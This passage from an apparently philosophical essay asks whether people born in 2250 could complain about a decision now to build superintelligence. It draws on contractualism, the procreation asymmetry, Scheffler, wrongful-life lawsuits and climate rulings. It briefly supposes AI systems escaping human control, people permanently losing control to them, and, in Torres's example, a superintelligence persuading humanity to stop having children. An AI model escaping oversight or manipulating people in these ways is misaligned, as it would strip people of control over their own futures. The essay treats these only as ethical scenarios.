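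The approach also has trouble with people who have no counterparts in the other outcome. Suppose Build and Wait would each lead to 10 billion people at 70, but Build would also lead to a billion people at −20. A view that only compares counterparts cannot count these extra people's misery against Build. Harney also objects that the view treats replacing people as equivalent to harming them. If Ann lives at 70 and Bob at 40, we could change the outcome so that Ann lives at 40 and someone new replaces Bob and lives at 70. The levels are the same, although Ann has lost 30. But this objection is weaker against Hare, who says that making things worse for a particular person matters too.

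According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jeffrey Reiman's version puts the identity of the person harmed behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own place in it. Someone who knew only that they would be one of the 10 billion future people would choose Wait, because life at 70 is better than life at 40.

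The choice is harder if Build leads to 100 billion people at level 10. Someone who is certain to exist should still prefer Wait, but someone who might never exist, and would like to, could prefer Build because it creates ten times as many people. So besides hiding people's identities from them, we have to decide whether they know that they will exist, and that decision can determine which option they should prefer.

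*Personal Concern and Chains of Counterparts* (2011) discusses a later argument of Hare's that does not rely on descriptions. The argument assumes that we should prefer an outcome if some people are better off and nobody is worse off. It also assumes that our preferences should be transitive, so if we prefer A to B and B to C, we should prefer A to C. We can imagine a long series of possible outcomes that starts with Build and ends with Wait. At each step everyone is slightly better off, and their genes and histories change so little that they are still the same people. We should prefer each outcome to the one before it, so we should prefer Wait to Build, even though nobody at the end of the series is the same person as anyone at the start.

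Someone who thinks a person can come only from one particular egg and sperm will say the series fails at some point. Even if it doesn't, the series gives us a reason to prefer Wait but doesn't show that anyone under Build has lost anything.

### Could she have been someone else?

If the woman in 2250 could herself have lived under Wait, she would have an ordinary complaint. Wolf's looser account of identity is meant to allow such claims. He compares the usual view of future people to Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, in which unborn souls pester couples until they agree to have a child. He thinks the non-identity problem is partly an illusion that comes from imagining that people have fixed identities before they exist.

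In one of Wolf's cases, a drunken doctor loses test results showing that a patient, Alph, should wait a year before conceiving. Unaware of this, Alph conceives Beth without waiting, and she has a serious birth defect. On Wolf's view, we have no basis for denying that Beth could have been born healthy, so she may have a complaint against the doctor.

Wolf also points out that the problem affects what a liberal government may do. John Stuart Mill held that the state may restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. If climate change cannot harm people who owe their existence to it, Mill's principle seems to forbid restrictions for their sake. The same reasoning would forbid a government to stop a company from building superintelligence if the aim were to protect people in 2250, but not if the aim were to protect people alive now.

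Counterpart theories also loosen the idea of identity. On these theories, what could have happened to you depends on what happens to relevantly similar people in other possible outcomes. But in an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, your father never meets your mother and has a very different first child at another time. Most of us would say that child could not have been you. The woman's counterpart is even harder to pick out among the 10 billion people under Wait. We could choose someone with the same job in the same town, but our main reason would be to give the woman something to complain about.

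The encyclopedia also describes a more practical suggestion from Mulgan. Many people assume that the same future people will exist whatever we do, and that a choice is wrong only if it makes someone worse off. Mulgan thinks both beliefs are mistaken, but that a good moral code might teach them because together they lead people to protect future generations. This would be a reason not to correct a politician who says we owe it to future generations to act, but it would not give those generations a complaint of their own.

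### Principles nobody could reasonably reject

Scanlon's contractualism doesn't require the woman to have been better off under Wait. It holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that no one could reasonably reject. To test a principle, we compare the strongest objection any individual would have to it with the strongest individual objections to the alternatives. Small benefits to many people cannot add up to outweigh one person's serious objection.

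Rahul Kumar (2018), in *Risking Future Generations*, argues that these objections belong to "standpoints", or types of person, and not to particular individuals. We can set speed limits without knowing who will be standing beside the road, because we know that pedestrians in general have strong reasons to avoid serious injury. Similarly, we know that people in 2250, whoever they turn out to be, will have reasons to want to live long and have control over their lives.

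Kumar thinks risk is general in the same way. A man's risk of going bald before 50 depends on how many men like him go bald by that age. Suppose a doctor tells a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving because their child may otherwise have severe birth defects. They ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Genetic tests might later show that this child was never going to have the defects, but the parents still put their child at risk, given the evidence available at the time. The builders can put the people of 2250 at risk in the same sense.

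If a principle is about a type of person, a particular person can complain because she fits the description. The philosopher Corey Katz separates two claims that contractualists make about such principles. The first is that they get around the non-identity problem by leaving out particular identities, and the second is that breaking one still wrongs a particular person. The second is harder to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people in general have a reason to avoid the side effects of an infertility treatment, but a person who needed that treatment in order to exist is in a different position.

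Kumar leaves any interest in existing out of the standpoint. That seems fair for the people of 2250, since someone will occupy their standpoint under either option. It seems less fair for digital minds that could exist only under Build, because nobody would occupy their standpoint if society waited.

### Imposing a risk of catastrophe

Like Bradley and Saad, Kumar thinks a gamble can wrong people even if it turns out well. If a society imposes an unjustified risk of catastrophe on people in 2250, it wrongs them even if they all live long and happy lives. They might not wholly regret the decision, since they would not exist without it, but they could still blame those who made it. If nobody ends up living in the further future, Kumar says the decision was still wrong, although it did not wrong the people who would have lived then.

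Whether the risk is unjustified depends on what society gains. In Parfit's Risky Policy, the gain is a somewhat higher standard of living, which is a poor reason to endanger anyone's life. Superintelligence might cure people who are now dying. A patient with cancer would have a strong objection to a principle that required society to wait, and under Kumar's test we have to weigh that objection against those of people at risk in 2250. Each objection counts for less if the harm is less likely. Building superintelligence for convenience clearly fails the test, but whether building it to save lives also fails depends on how these objections compare.

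Kumar insists that we owe this to future people themselves because we usually treat what we owe to particular people as more urgent than a general duty to improve the world. If we owed duties to living people but had only a general duty to make the future better, a government could put today's jobs ahead of a safe climate almost automatically. A duty owed to future people would be weighed on equal terms with duties to the living.

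Elizabeth Finneron-Burns also defends a contractualist solution, but hers doesn't use standpoints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks we owe justification to people who will in fact exist, just as we do to people alive now, but not to people who are merely possible. She argues that someone could reasonably reject a principle that left them with a life barely worth living, even if they existed only because of that principle. A catastrophe that reduced its survivors to level 1 would therefore give each of them an objection. It is less clear whether people at level 40, or people who lived well because the gamble paid off, would have one.

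According to the encyclopedia, it is doubtful that people who will exist can have a special status that merely possible people lack. Under Build, the people at 40 will exist and the people at 70 are merely possible, while under Wait the reverse is true. So the builders can't identify the people they owe a justification to until they have decided what to do. They could instead ask, for each option, whether anyone who would exist under it could object. If the people at 40 could object to Build and nobody at 70 could object to Wait, the builders should wait. But if people under both options had serious objections, the builders would have to compare those objections, including those of people who will never exist.

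### Who is left with a complaint?

The table applies these views to the woman in 2250. The last column covers the case where the AI systems could have caused a catastrophe during her lifetime but didn't.

| View | Can she complain that she has no say? | Can she complain about the risk alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts | Yes, if she was as likely to exist under Wait | No |
| Hare on descriptions | No, only "the next generation" is worse off | No |
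| Wolf | Yes, if she could have lived under Wait | No |
| Kumar | Yes, if people in her position could reasonably reject having no say | Yes, if the risk was unjustified |
| Finneron-Burns | Yes, if she herself could reasonably reject having no say | Unclear |

None of these views favours a ban in principle. If superintelligence would lead to lives at a welfare level of 90 and a ban to lives at 70, Harry's expected welfare is higher without the ban, and the ban makes the next generation worse off. The man who dies of cancer at age 50 under a ban could also say that people in his position had good reason to reject the ban.

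Contractualism is the most promising of these approaches for the woman in 2250, because she doesn't have to show that she could have lived a better life. But her complaint is less personal than that of someone the builders made worse off. Kumar accepts that she would be blaming them for their attitude to whoever lived in the future, and anyone born in her place could make the same complaint.

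## Can living people object on their own account, even if humanity ends?

If superintelligence killed everyone before anyone conceived another child, nobody would be alive in 2250 to object. The people who would have lived then would be merely possible people, who could have existed but never will. We can still say extinction makes the world impersonally worse. But if an objection has to belong to somebody, it must belong either to people who never exist or to people who are alive when the builders decide.

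### Happy lives and miserable lives

If you know that any child you conceive will suffer terribly all its life, you have a strong reason not to conceive one. You don't seem to have a similar reason to conceive a child just because you know it would be happy. Philosophers call this pair of beliefs the procreation asymmetry. It implies that there is a strong reason not to create people at level −20, but no reason to create people at level 70 just because their lives would be good. If so, the loss of those good lives is no reason to prevent extinction.

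Narveson explained the asymmetry by pointing out that a miserable child will exist and have a justified complaint, while a happy child we never create will not exist to complain. The philosopher Timothy Sprigge replied that a happy child would have a reason to be grateful, so we need to know why complaints count and gratitude doesn't. Parfit thinks that being created can be good for people as well as bad. He allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but only by degree.

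A strict asymmetry also makes it hard to justify having any children. Suppose that under Wait, 99 per cent of the 10 billion future people live at level 70 and the other 100 million live at −20. If misery counts against creating people and happiness counts for nothing, this population has 2 billion units of welfare counting against its creation and none in favour. On this view, it would be better to let humanity die out, although almost everyone would have been glad to live. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, raise a similar objection to the idea that adding happy people is morally neutral.

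In *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, Pummer avoids this result by arguing, much like Mogensen, that happiness can justify creating people without requiring us to create them. The happiness of the 99 per cent could then justify having a next generation despite the misery of the rest. But if we consider only the people who would be created, we could also permissibly choose to have no next generation.

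The philosopher Johann Frick offers a deeper explanation in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). He argues that our reasons to make people's lives go well depend on their existing, much as you have a reason to keep the promises you make but no reason to make extra promises just to keep them. On this view, we should make sure that anyone we create has a good life, and we can't fail in this if we create nobody. Frick thinks this approach also solves the non-identity problem, since a society that is going to have a next generation anyway can have a reason to choose the one that will live better.

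On this account, Build is objectionable for future people's sake if it leads to 10 billion people at level 40, but not if it leads to no people at all. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) object that Frick explains the asymmetry only by assuming another one that also needs explaining. The promise example has the same difficulty, because we can ask why breaking a promise is worse than never making one, while keeping a promise is no better.

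### Can people who never exist complain?

Finneron-Burns denies that merely possible people can have complaints. Her main argument, as Beard and Kaczmarek present it, is that wronging people means ignoring their interests, and if we don't create someone, we have ignored nobody's interests. She adds that existence isn't an interest, because you have to exist before you can have any. She also worries that if people could complain about not being created, almost everything we do would be wrong, since even everyday acts prevent some people from existing.

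Beard and Kaczmarek reply that we should look at the outcome in which these people exist. The 10 billion people under Wait would have good lives and be glad of them, so a society that chose extinction instead would be passing up something good for them. The argument doesn't require that never existing is worse for them. We already reason like this about misery, since we consider a child's future suffering when deciding whether to conceive it.

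Beard and Kaczmarek respond to the worry about everyday acts by suggesting that benefits to people who will exist anyway should count for more than the benefit of being created. They admit that none of this would force a contractualist to accept complaints from merely possible people.

The worry is more serious than this reply suggests. If merely possible people can complain, then in the original Build or Wait, 10 billion people have a complaint whatever society does. Under Build, 10 billion people miss out on lives at 70, and under Wait, a different 10 billion miss out on lives at 40. These complaints add up to 700 billion against Build and 400 billion against Wait, which gives the same ranking as the total view.

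Contractualists would refuse to add up people's complaints and would compare the strongest individual complaints instead. But suppose Build led to a single person living at level 90. That person's complaint against Wait would be 90, while nobody's complaint against Build would be more than 70. The contractualist method would then require us to choose a world with one person over a world with 10 billion people living almost as well. It seems better to treat the loss of future lives as an impersonal reason against extinction than as a complaint from people who never exist.

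### A thousand years without children

Parfit's final paper begins with a case where no other reason supports this impersonal one. Suppose we discover a treatment that lets us live for a thousand years but leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses to take it. After a thousand years, we all die and human history ends.

Nobody dies young, and everyone gets what they chose. On the person-affecting principle, this is not wrong, because it is worse for no one who ever lives. Parfit thinks that verdict is a deep mistake, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. If 8.3 billion people each live for a thousand years, they live 8.3 trillion years in total. A population of 10 billion that lasted for a million years would have about 1,200 times as many years of life. Parfit concludes that the long lives would be much less good for us than humanity's survival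 would be for all the people who could come later.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) defends the opposite view. Torres distinguishes "Going Extinct", the process of dying out, from "Being Extinct", the state that follows, and argues that only the process can be bad. In one example, a superintelligence persuades everyone that it is wrong to have children, and humanity fades away over 120 years. Torres sees nothing bad about this result if the superintelligence's arguments are good and nobody is coerced.

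The living have no objection in Parfit's case because they all agreed to the treatment. Superintelligence could make a similar offer possible, since Bostrom imagines lives of 1,400 years in his calculation. But campaigners mainly worry about a catastrophe that would kill people who never agreed to it.

### What living people would lose

In *What’s wrong with human extinction?* (2017), Finneron-Burns considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong:

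1. Millions of people would never be born.
2. Civilisation and rational life would come to an end.
3. People alive at the time would suffer or die.
4. The experience would be psychologically traumatic in several ways.

She argues that a contractualist can accept only reasons 3 and 4, because only they give particular people an objection. On her view, how wrong extinction is therefore depends on how it happens. If people freely stopped having children and nobody suffered as a result, extinction would not be wrong at all.

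By contrast, an AI catastrophe that killed all 8.3 billion people alive would take away 332 billion years of life if they had an average of 40 years left. Every victim would exist whatever the builders decided, so the non-identity argument does not answer their complaints. Even an instant, painless catastrophe would deprive them of those years. The ancient philosopher Epicurus held that death cannot harm the person who dies, and someone who agrees with him would deny that this loss is bad for the victims.

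Children already born have some of the strongest complaints. A three-year-old could lose about 70 years of life and can't consent to the risk. But another three-year-old might have a fatal disease that only superintelligence could cure in time, and could object just as seriously to a ban. We have to consider the children on both sides.

Dying out might also involve a special kind of suffering. Torres points out that we often comfort people in bad times by telling them it's not the end of the world, which we couldn't truthfully say in this case. Parents would know that their children were about to die too, and that nobody would be left to remember any of them.

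### Scheffler on those who come after us

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that if humanity ended, we would lose something important even if we all lived out our natural lives. His lectures *The Afterlife* (2012) and a later essay, *The Importance of the Afterlife. Seriously*, use "afterlife" to mean other people's lives after our own deaths. In the essay, he asks readers to imagine that they will die peacefully at a great age, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth 30 days later. He thinks most of us would be horrified, and many of our activities would begin to seem pointless. A cancer researcher might give up, since a cure would probably come too late to help anyone. A carpenter might no longer care about building things to last.

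One explanation is that we don't want our families to die in the collision. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humanity has become infertile and nobody has been born for more than 25 years. Nobody dies early in this case, but Scheffler thinks people would still despair. We usually live happily knowing that everyone now alive will die, so we must be upset that nobody new will replace them. He concludes that even a selfish tycoon depends on the future existence of strangers.

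This gives living people a complaint about extinction that doesn't depend on what we owe future people. It fits reason 4 in Finneron-Burns's list but goes further, because people can lose more than peace of mind. If extinction came without warning, nobody would have time to despair, but the researcher's years of work on a cure would still have been for nothing.

Scheffler's later work gives a wider range of reasons to care about future generations, which Greaves lists as reasons of interest, love, valuation and reciprocity. The cancer researcher has a reason of interest, because the success of her work depends on there being patients. Someone who loves humanity can want it to survive, much as we want a friend to survive. We have reasons of valuation because we want the things we value to last, and Torres quotes Scheffler's examples, including beautiful singing, hilarious jokes and warm family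 celebrations. We have reasons of reciprocity because future people depend on us for their existence, and we depend on them for much of the point of what we do.

These reasons depend partly on psychology, which varies from person to person. Some people might find enough meaning in music, friendship and food, which would survive in an infertile world, although Scheffler expects them to be tinged with sadness. People who lived for a thousand years could also finish many projects that now take several generations. They might think the bargain was good for most of that time and regret it only in the last century.

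Superintelligent machines might carry on after us. Torres notes that Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include the machines that killed us. Crocker (2021) quotes Scheffler's claim that what matters to us is that the chain of generations continues, but doubts that our successors need to be related to us in familiar ways. If Crocker is right, some people might be content for digital minds to succeed us, but they could still object to being killed.

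### Carey's argument from the living

Besides objecting to extinction, living people may be able to object to futures in which humanity survives but people live badly. The philosopher Brian Carey argues that our duties to people alive now require much the same conduct as duties to future people would, if we had such duties.

Suppose Albert has promised Charlie that he won't steal from Betty. He shouldn't steal from her even without the promise, but if he can't explain why, the promise still gives him sufficient reason not to. Carey calls this "moral overdetermination", because more than one reason is sufficient for the same act. Philosophers may never agree about why it is wrong to leave later generations in a bad state, but duties to the living could be reason enough not to do it.

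The relevant duty concerns people's ability to raise children who will flourish. Carey defines a fully flourishing life as one in which a person achieves the projects most valuable to them. Nobody has to have children, but Carey thinks people have a strong interest in being able to choose to raise children with a good chance of such a life. Taking away that choice harms people even if they would never have chosen to raise children.

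Suppose a policy makes life better for many generations, until Generation Y finds that it can no longer give its children a good chance of flourishing. Carey reasons backwards:

1. The members of Generation Y lack an important choice, so they cannot fully flourish themselves.
2. Their parents in Generation X therefore could not raise fully flourishing children either, and lack the same choice.
3. The same is true of the generation before that, and so on, back to the children who were alive when the adults adopted the policy.

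Those children would have existed whatever the adults did. The policy makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been, so the non-identity argument does not affect their complaint.

The argument depends heavily on the word "fully". If a life falls short as soon as one important thing is missing, the problem passes back through every generation without shrinking. But it may instead shrink with each generation further back. Suppose people born in 2250 live 30 levels lower under Build than the people who would have lived under Wait, and each generation of parents loses a fixed share of what their children's generation loses. The table shows how much earlier generations would lose if nothing else about their lives differs.

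| Share that passes back to parents | One generation earlier | Three generations earlier | Seven generations earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 15 | 3.75 | 0.23 |
| One-tenth | 3 | 0.03 | 0.000003 |

If a generation is about 30 years, the last column represents roughly today's children. They might have a real complaint about what happens in 2250 if parents share half of their children's losses, but hardly any if parents share only a tenth. Carey's argument is more useful when the damage comes sooner. If people lose control of their societies in 2050, a child who is five in 2026 will be 29 and perhaps about to start a family. She can object both to living without a say and to being unable to offer her children anything better.

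Carey accepts that large benefits to the living can outweigh this loss. A policy that provides basic goods such as food or healthcare is easier to justify than one that makes comfortable people richer. A cure for a common cancer might justify some risk to later generations, but adding another thousand years to already long lives would be harder to defend. Carey also admits that these duties are probably not our strongest reasons to protect the future. Likewise, we would like Albert to leave Betty's money alone because it is hers, not just because of what he told Charlie.

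### A chain of parents and children

A related argument starts from the overlap between generations and doesn't assume that later losses make living people's lives go worse. A mother in 2026 owes her five-year-old daughter a decent start in life. She also owes her daughter the means to give her own children such a start, because the daughter will owe them that once they exist. Those children will in turn need the means to provide for theirs.

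Each duty is owed to someone who already exists, so nobody has to owe anything directly to a woman born in 2250. She still benefits, because the chain of duties reaches her parents. If the generation in charge in 2026 permanently gives up control to AI systems, it breaks the chain at the first link, because its children will be unable to pass on a say in society even if they want to.

A critic might say that if the daughter can't give her children a say, she has no duty to give them one, and so loses nothing she needs. But if someone steals the money a father needs to feed his children, we don't think the theft is harmless just because it excuses him from feeding them. The thief has wronged him by leaving him unable to look after his family.

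It is harder to say what parents must pass on. If they owe their children only comfort and affection, parents in a prosperous society run by AI systems can still meet that duty. They fail only if a decent start includes the prospect of sharing in government. A generation that had never had a say in government might also expect less for its children than its ancestors did, so the duty could shrink with each generation without anyone noticing a breach.

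### Can a community be worse off?

A community can last much longer than any of its members. Wales will probably still exist in 2250 whether or not anyone builds superintelligence, although different people will live there in each case. If Build leads to a Welsh parliament that can't change anything important, Wales is worse off than it would have been. We can make this comparison for the country but not for any of the people living there in 2250.

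The same reasoning might apply to humanity as a whole. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the idea that we should preserve humanity because it is valuable for its own sake (has "final value"). Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, notes that several theorists have recently appealed to such values in addition to the welfare of future people. Knutzen (2022), in *Unfinished Business*, develops the related idea that extinction would cut off humanity's unfinished projects, such as completing a scientific theory of the universe or achieving lasting peace.

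It isn't clear that a community can have a complaint of its own. Suppose the people of a village gradually and happily give up their old language until nobody speaks it. Something valuable has been lost, but it is hard to say who has been wronged. A country can also grow richer and more powerful while most of its citizens become miserable, and we would not say that its success makes up for their misery. A community seems to matter largely because of what it means to the people in it.

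It also has to remain the same community. After two centuries of superintelligence, Wales might have merged with its neighbours, or its population might be mostly digital minds. The word "humanity" is also imprecise, since philosophers use it in many different ways, as Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’*. Humans could survive comfortably as a biological species after losing everything people now value about human civilisation.

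Living members have the more convincing complaint. A woman who has spent her life teaching Welsh can object to a decision that will destroy the language after she dies, because it will undo her work. She exists whatever society decides, and she can object without claiming that Wales itself has interests.

### Distance, indifference and consent

Complaints based on what people care about weaken as the danger gets further in the future. Scheffler's asteroid is frightening partly because it arrives 30 days after your death. If it arrived in 10,000 years, most cancer researchers would keep working. So if superintelligence kept humanity comfortable for several centuries and then let it die out, living people would have much less to object to on their own account, even though the impersonal loss could be almost as large.

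Humanity will end eventually, so some generation must be the last. Handfield argues that the strongest reasons to prolong our species will come from the particular attachments and projects of the final few generations. This helps explain why we might object to being among them, but it gives us less reason to care whether humanity lasts another thousand years or another million.

A man with no children and no interest in what happens after his death has no complaint of Scheffler's kind, though he can still object to being killed. If everyone shared his attitude, this part of the case against extinction would disappear, even though the same number of future lives would be at stake.

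Finally, people can give up their objections. Some old or ill people might accept a high risk of extinction for a chance at a cure. But they can accept it only for themselves, and launching a superintelligence would impose the same risk on their neighbours. Agreement also means little if a superintelligence has manipulated people into giving it, so it matters that the arguments against having children in Torres's example are good ones.

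Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past*, argue that even unanimous agreement would not be enough to justify ending humanity. Earlier generations gave up "life, limb and livelihood" for the good of posterity, and choosing to end humanity would wrong them by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. Finneron-Burns (2022), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replies that this core argument assumes, without support, that existing is an important benefit. If that is right, the appeal to the dead does not avoid the dispute about merely possible people.

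In practice, unanimous agreement is impossible. About 11 million babies are born every month, and none of them can consent to a gamble with their lives. By the time the youngest child alive today was old enough to agree, there would be more than 2 billion younger children.

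## Do future people have standing in courts and in democratic decisions?

A newborn cannot agree to a gamble with its life, but if a hospital injures it, its parents can sue on its behalf. So a person can have a complaint without being able to press it, as long as someone else can. Suppose the builders of a superintelligence wrong a woman born in 2250. By the time she can hire a lawyer, they will have been dead for well over a century, and no judge could give her back a say in how her country is run. To help her, someone would have to press her complaint before the decision to build it, when she doesn't exist and may never exist.

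### Wrongful life

Courts have faced the non-identity problem directly in "wrongful life" suits, like the Israeli case that Heyd discusses. In these, a disabled child claims damages from someone whose negligence led to the child's birth. The Supreme Court of California's *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982) shows the difficulty clearly. According to the family's complaint, a specialist tested James and Donna Turpin's daughter Hope in 1976 and wrongly concluded that her hearing was normal, when she was completely deaf because of a hereditary condition. Before they found out, the couple conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. They said they would not have conceived her if they had known.

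Joy sued for general damages for being born deaf, and for special damages for the extra cost of her teaching, training and hearing equipment. The court refused the general damages. Damages are meant to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the wrong. If the specialist had injured Joy in the womb, that position would have been life with normal hearing. But if he had diagnosed Hope correctly, Joy would not have been born. The court thought that nobody could rationally decide whether being born deaf was worse for her than never being born, or put a price on the difference.

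The judges doubted everyone would agree that even the shortest and most painful lives are better than none, and they noted that California lets dying patients refuse treatment. Yet their rule also denies general damages to children with such lives. A court that followed it would reject these claims from people at level −20 as well as people at level 40, which is closer to Heyd's view than to Boonin's.

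The court did let Joy claim special damages. Hearing equipment has a price, and parents could already recover such costs, so the court thought it odd that a child's care should depend on whether her parents were available to sue. Justice Mosk objected in dissent that it was inconsistent to allow special damages and refuse general damages for the same wrong. He had a point, because if Joy had never existed, she would have had no money as well as no bills. The court in effect treated never existing as having a bank balance of zero, which is the mistake Heyd warns against.

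Most courts have refused these claims. Caldwell (2010) counts 24 American states that had done so. In *Harriton v Stephens* (2006), the High Court of Australia named only California, New Jersey and Washington as states that allowed special damages. It also quoted the New Jersey court's explanation that its award rested on "the needs of the living" and did not assume that never existing would have been better. A child's needs are a good reason to pay for care, but they don't explain why the doctor should pay rather than the taxpayer.

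Alexia Harriton's mother caught rubella early in pregnancy, but a doctor wrongly assured her that it was something else. She would have had an abortion if he had told her the truth. Alexia was born with severe disabilities and needs constant care. *Wrongful life claims*, an article in the Medical Journal of Australia, reports that she lost her case by six votes to one. Justice Hayne reasoned that the law counts as damage only the difference between what a plaintiff has and what that same plaintiff would have had, so Alexia could not be compared with a healthy person, who would have been somebody else. Justice Crennan added that no one has any experience of non-existence to offer as evidence.

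Stretton (2006), in *Harriton v Stephens; Waller v James*, argues that the court was wrong to treat comparison with non-existence as impossible. A judge who dissented at an earlier stage of the case reasoned that wrongdoers normally have to prove any benefits they say offset the harm, so a child should not lose her case just because she can't put a value on non-existence. This works if the disability itself is the harm, as it would be for Harman. On the comparative account, the wrongdoer does not yet have to prove any benefits, because the child has not shown any harm for them to offset.

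These rulings are weak evidence about whether the woman in 2250 has a moral complaint, because the judges were applying a rule about compensation that already contains the comparative account of harm. But she could not expect much from a court that applied the same rule, even if the builders were still alive. The court could not compensate her for the 30 levels between her life and the lives people would have had under Wait, because she was never going to have them. She also has no special expenses to recover, since no equipment would give her a say.

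### Children who sued for the unborn

Future people have more to gain from a lawsuit that changes a policy before it harms anyone. In the 1993 Philippine case *Oposa v. Factoran*, children and their parents sued to make the government cancel logging licences. The Supreme Court allowed the children to sue on behalf of their own generation and generations not yet born. University College Cork's *Oposa v Factoran* quotes the court as finding "no difficulty" in this. The court relied on intergenerational responsibility and the right to a balanced and healthful ecology.

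Ending the logging, however, would change who is born, so if the children won, the people who would have grown up without forests would never exist. A lawyer representing those people would be trying to ensure that none of them were ever born. The suit makes more sense if the clients are whoever lives in the Philippines later. People who fit that description will have more forest if the suit succeeds, even though winning changes who they are.

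The ruling also mattered less to the outcome than its fame suggests, because the children had rights of their own and could have sued on those alone.

In its 2021 climate order, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered complaints that the Federal Climate Change Act let the country emit too much before 2030. The court stressed that the people who brought the case were relying on their own rights, because unborn people and future generations do not yet have any. It accepted that the state must protect future generations, but called this duty "solely objective", meaning that it binds the state although no one holds a matching right.

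The complainants won on a narrower point about freedom. Almost everything people do causes some emissions, and carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere. If Germany used up most of its remaining carbon budget by 2030, it would then have to impose drastic restrictions at short notice, and the complainants would have to live with them. The court let them sue before that happened because afterwards it could be too late to put things right. *Of Carbon Budgets, Factual Uncertainties, and Intergenerational Equity* therefore interprets the order as protecting the future rights of generations already living.

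This reasoning avoids the non-identity problem in two ways. The complainants exist whatever the legislature does, so they have ordinary complaints. And the objective duty is owed to nobody in particular, so, like Parfit's Q, it doesn't depend on who will be born. But nobody can bring a case based on that duty alone. The court turned away two environmental associations that tried to bring complaints as "advocates of nature", because the constitution doesn't provide for such complaints. If no living person had been affected, the duty would still have existed, but nobody could have asked the court to enforce it.

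A German teenager might one day use similar arguments against a policy that gradually and irreversibly handed public decisions over to AI systems, but that case would be harder to win. In the climate case, the constitution already required the state to protect the climate, and the court could start from an estimate of how much carbon the country had left to emit. There is no comparable estimate of how much control a country can hand over before it can no longer regain it.

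### International courts

Courts have since said more about future generations without settling what anyone owes them. Lawrence (2026), in *The ICJ Advisory Opinion on Climate Change and Future Generations*, explains that the European Court of Human Rights relaxed its rules on standing in a 2024 climate case brought by a Swiss association, KlimaSeniorinnen, partly because children and future generations cannot take part in today's decisions. This argument is based on people's lack of a voice rather than any loss of welfare, so it seems to avoid the non-identity problem. But being left out of a decision is a disadvantage only if you have something at stake in it, and the non-identity problem casts doubt on whether future people do.

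The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what duties states have to protect the climate for present and future generations, and what follows for the people affected if states fail. In its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the court called present generations "trustees of humanity" and said that states must have "due regard" to the interests of later ones. But it used fairness between generations only as a guide to interpreting existing rules, and did not decide whether states owe future generations anything. Its vice-president, Julia Sebutinde, wrote separately that states do.

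Lawrence worries that a government could satisfy the court by saying it had considered future generations and then carrying on as before. Lalonde (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on State Obligations around Climate Change*, thinks the opinion leaves future generations in a legal "grey area", partly because courts still tend to act only after some harm has happened. That would be a serious weakness in a case about superintelligence if the first harm were so severe that no court could act afterwards.

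Under the opinion published by the United Nations, states must also do everything reasonably possible to prevent significant harm to the environment, even though they can't guarantee success. This part of the opinion may be more useful, because a state can breach the duty whether or not any particular person ends up worse off, so a breach doesn't depend on who is born. But the opinion applies the duty only to the environment, and extending it to AI would take a new treaty or a bold court ruling.

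The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in its climate opinion, also issued in July 2025. Lawrence quotes the court as seeing "an emerging trend" towards recognising future generations as holders of rights. The court told states not to place disproportionate burdens on future generations, but left it unclear whether anyone could bring a case in their name. The African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights was still working on its own climate opinion in September 2026.

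Legislatures have more freedom than courts because they can act without waiting for a complaint. A parliament could ban superintelligence purely for the sake of people born in 2250, even if it thought none of them would have a right to object. The current bills have a more immediate purpose. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links them to growing fears that powerful systems will escape human control, which would also endanger people alive today.

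### Who is affected by a decision?

According to the all-affected principle in political philosophy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. For example, if one town votes to dump its sewage in a river that supplies the next town with water, the people downstream can fairly say they should have had a vote. People born in 2250 seem to be in a similar position, since they will have to live with whatever society decides about superintelligence.

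But the next town exists however the vote goes, while who is alive in 2250 depends on the vote. If being affected means being made better or worse off, the decision does not affect people whose existence depends on it, so the principle would give them no say.

One could answer that this definition is too narrow, since a decision that determines whether you exist, and what your life is like if you do, surely affects you. But the decision also determines who never exists, so a broader definition would require us to hear from everyone who might have been born.

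We can't avoid this by consulting only the people who will exist, since we don't know who they are until we have decided. The political philosopher Robert Goodin described a similar circularity in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). Whom a vote affects depends on its result, which depends on who votes. His solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. If we count only people already alive, this leads to an enormous but finite electorate, perhaps the whole world, but we have no comparable list of possible people.

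A rival principle gives a say to everyone who will have to live under the rules, which doesn't require comparing anyone's life with what it would otherwise have been. Ordinary laws raise little difficulty for this principle, because a law passed in 2026 will bind a woman living in 2250 only if the parliaments of her own time keep it. But she will never be able to repeal a decision that permanently hands control to AI systems. If those systems decide what her government does, they are making the rules she lives under, though a critic might say that machines nobody can switch off are just a fact of life, like a flooded coastline.

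I think this is a better basis for her claim than the all-affected principle, but it leaves open how someone who does not exist could take part in a decision in 2026.

### Who is the public?

The Statement on Superintelligence would keep its prohibition in place until there is "strong public buy-in". This could mean the support of one country's voters or of people everywhere, and a good result in an opinion poll could be enough. A stricter standard would be the informed consent that doctors need from patients.

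Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, begins with a taxi driver approaching a rising drawbridge. The driver asks his passengers whether he should jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström complains that AI companies, unlike the driver, have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

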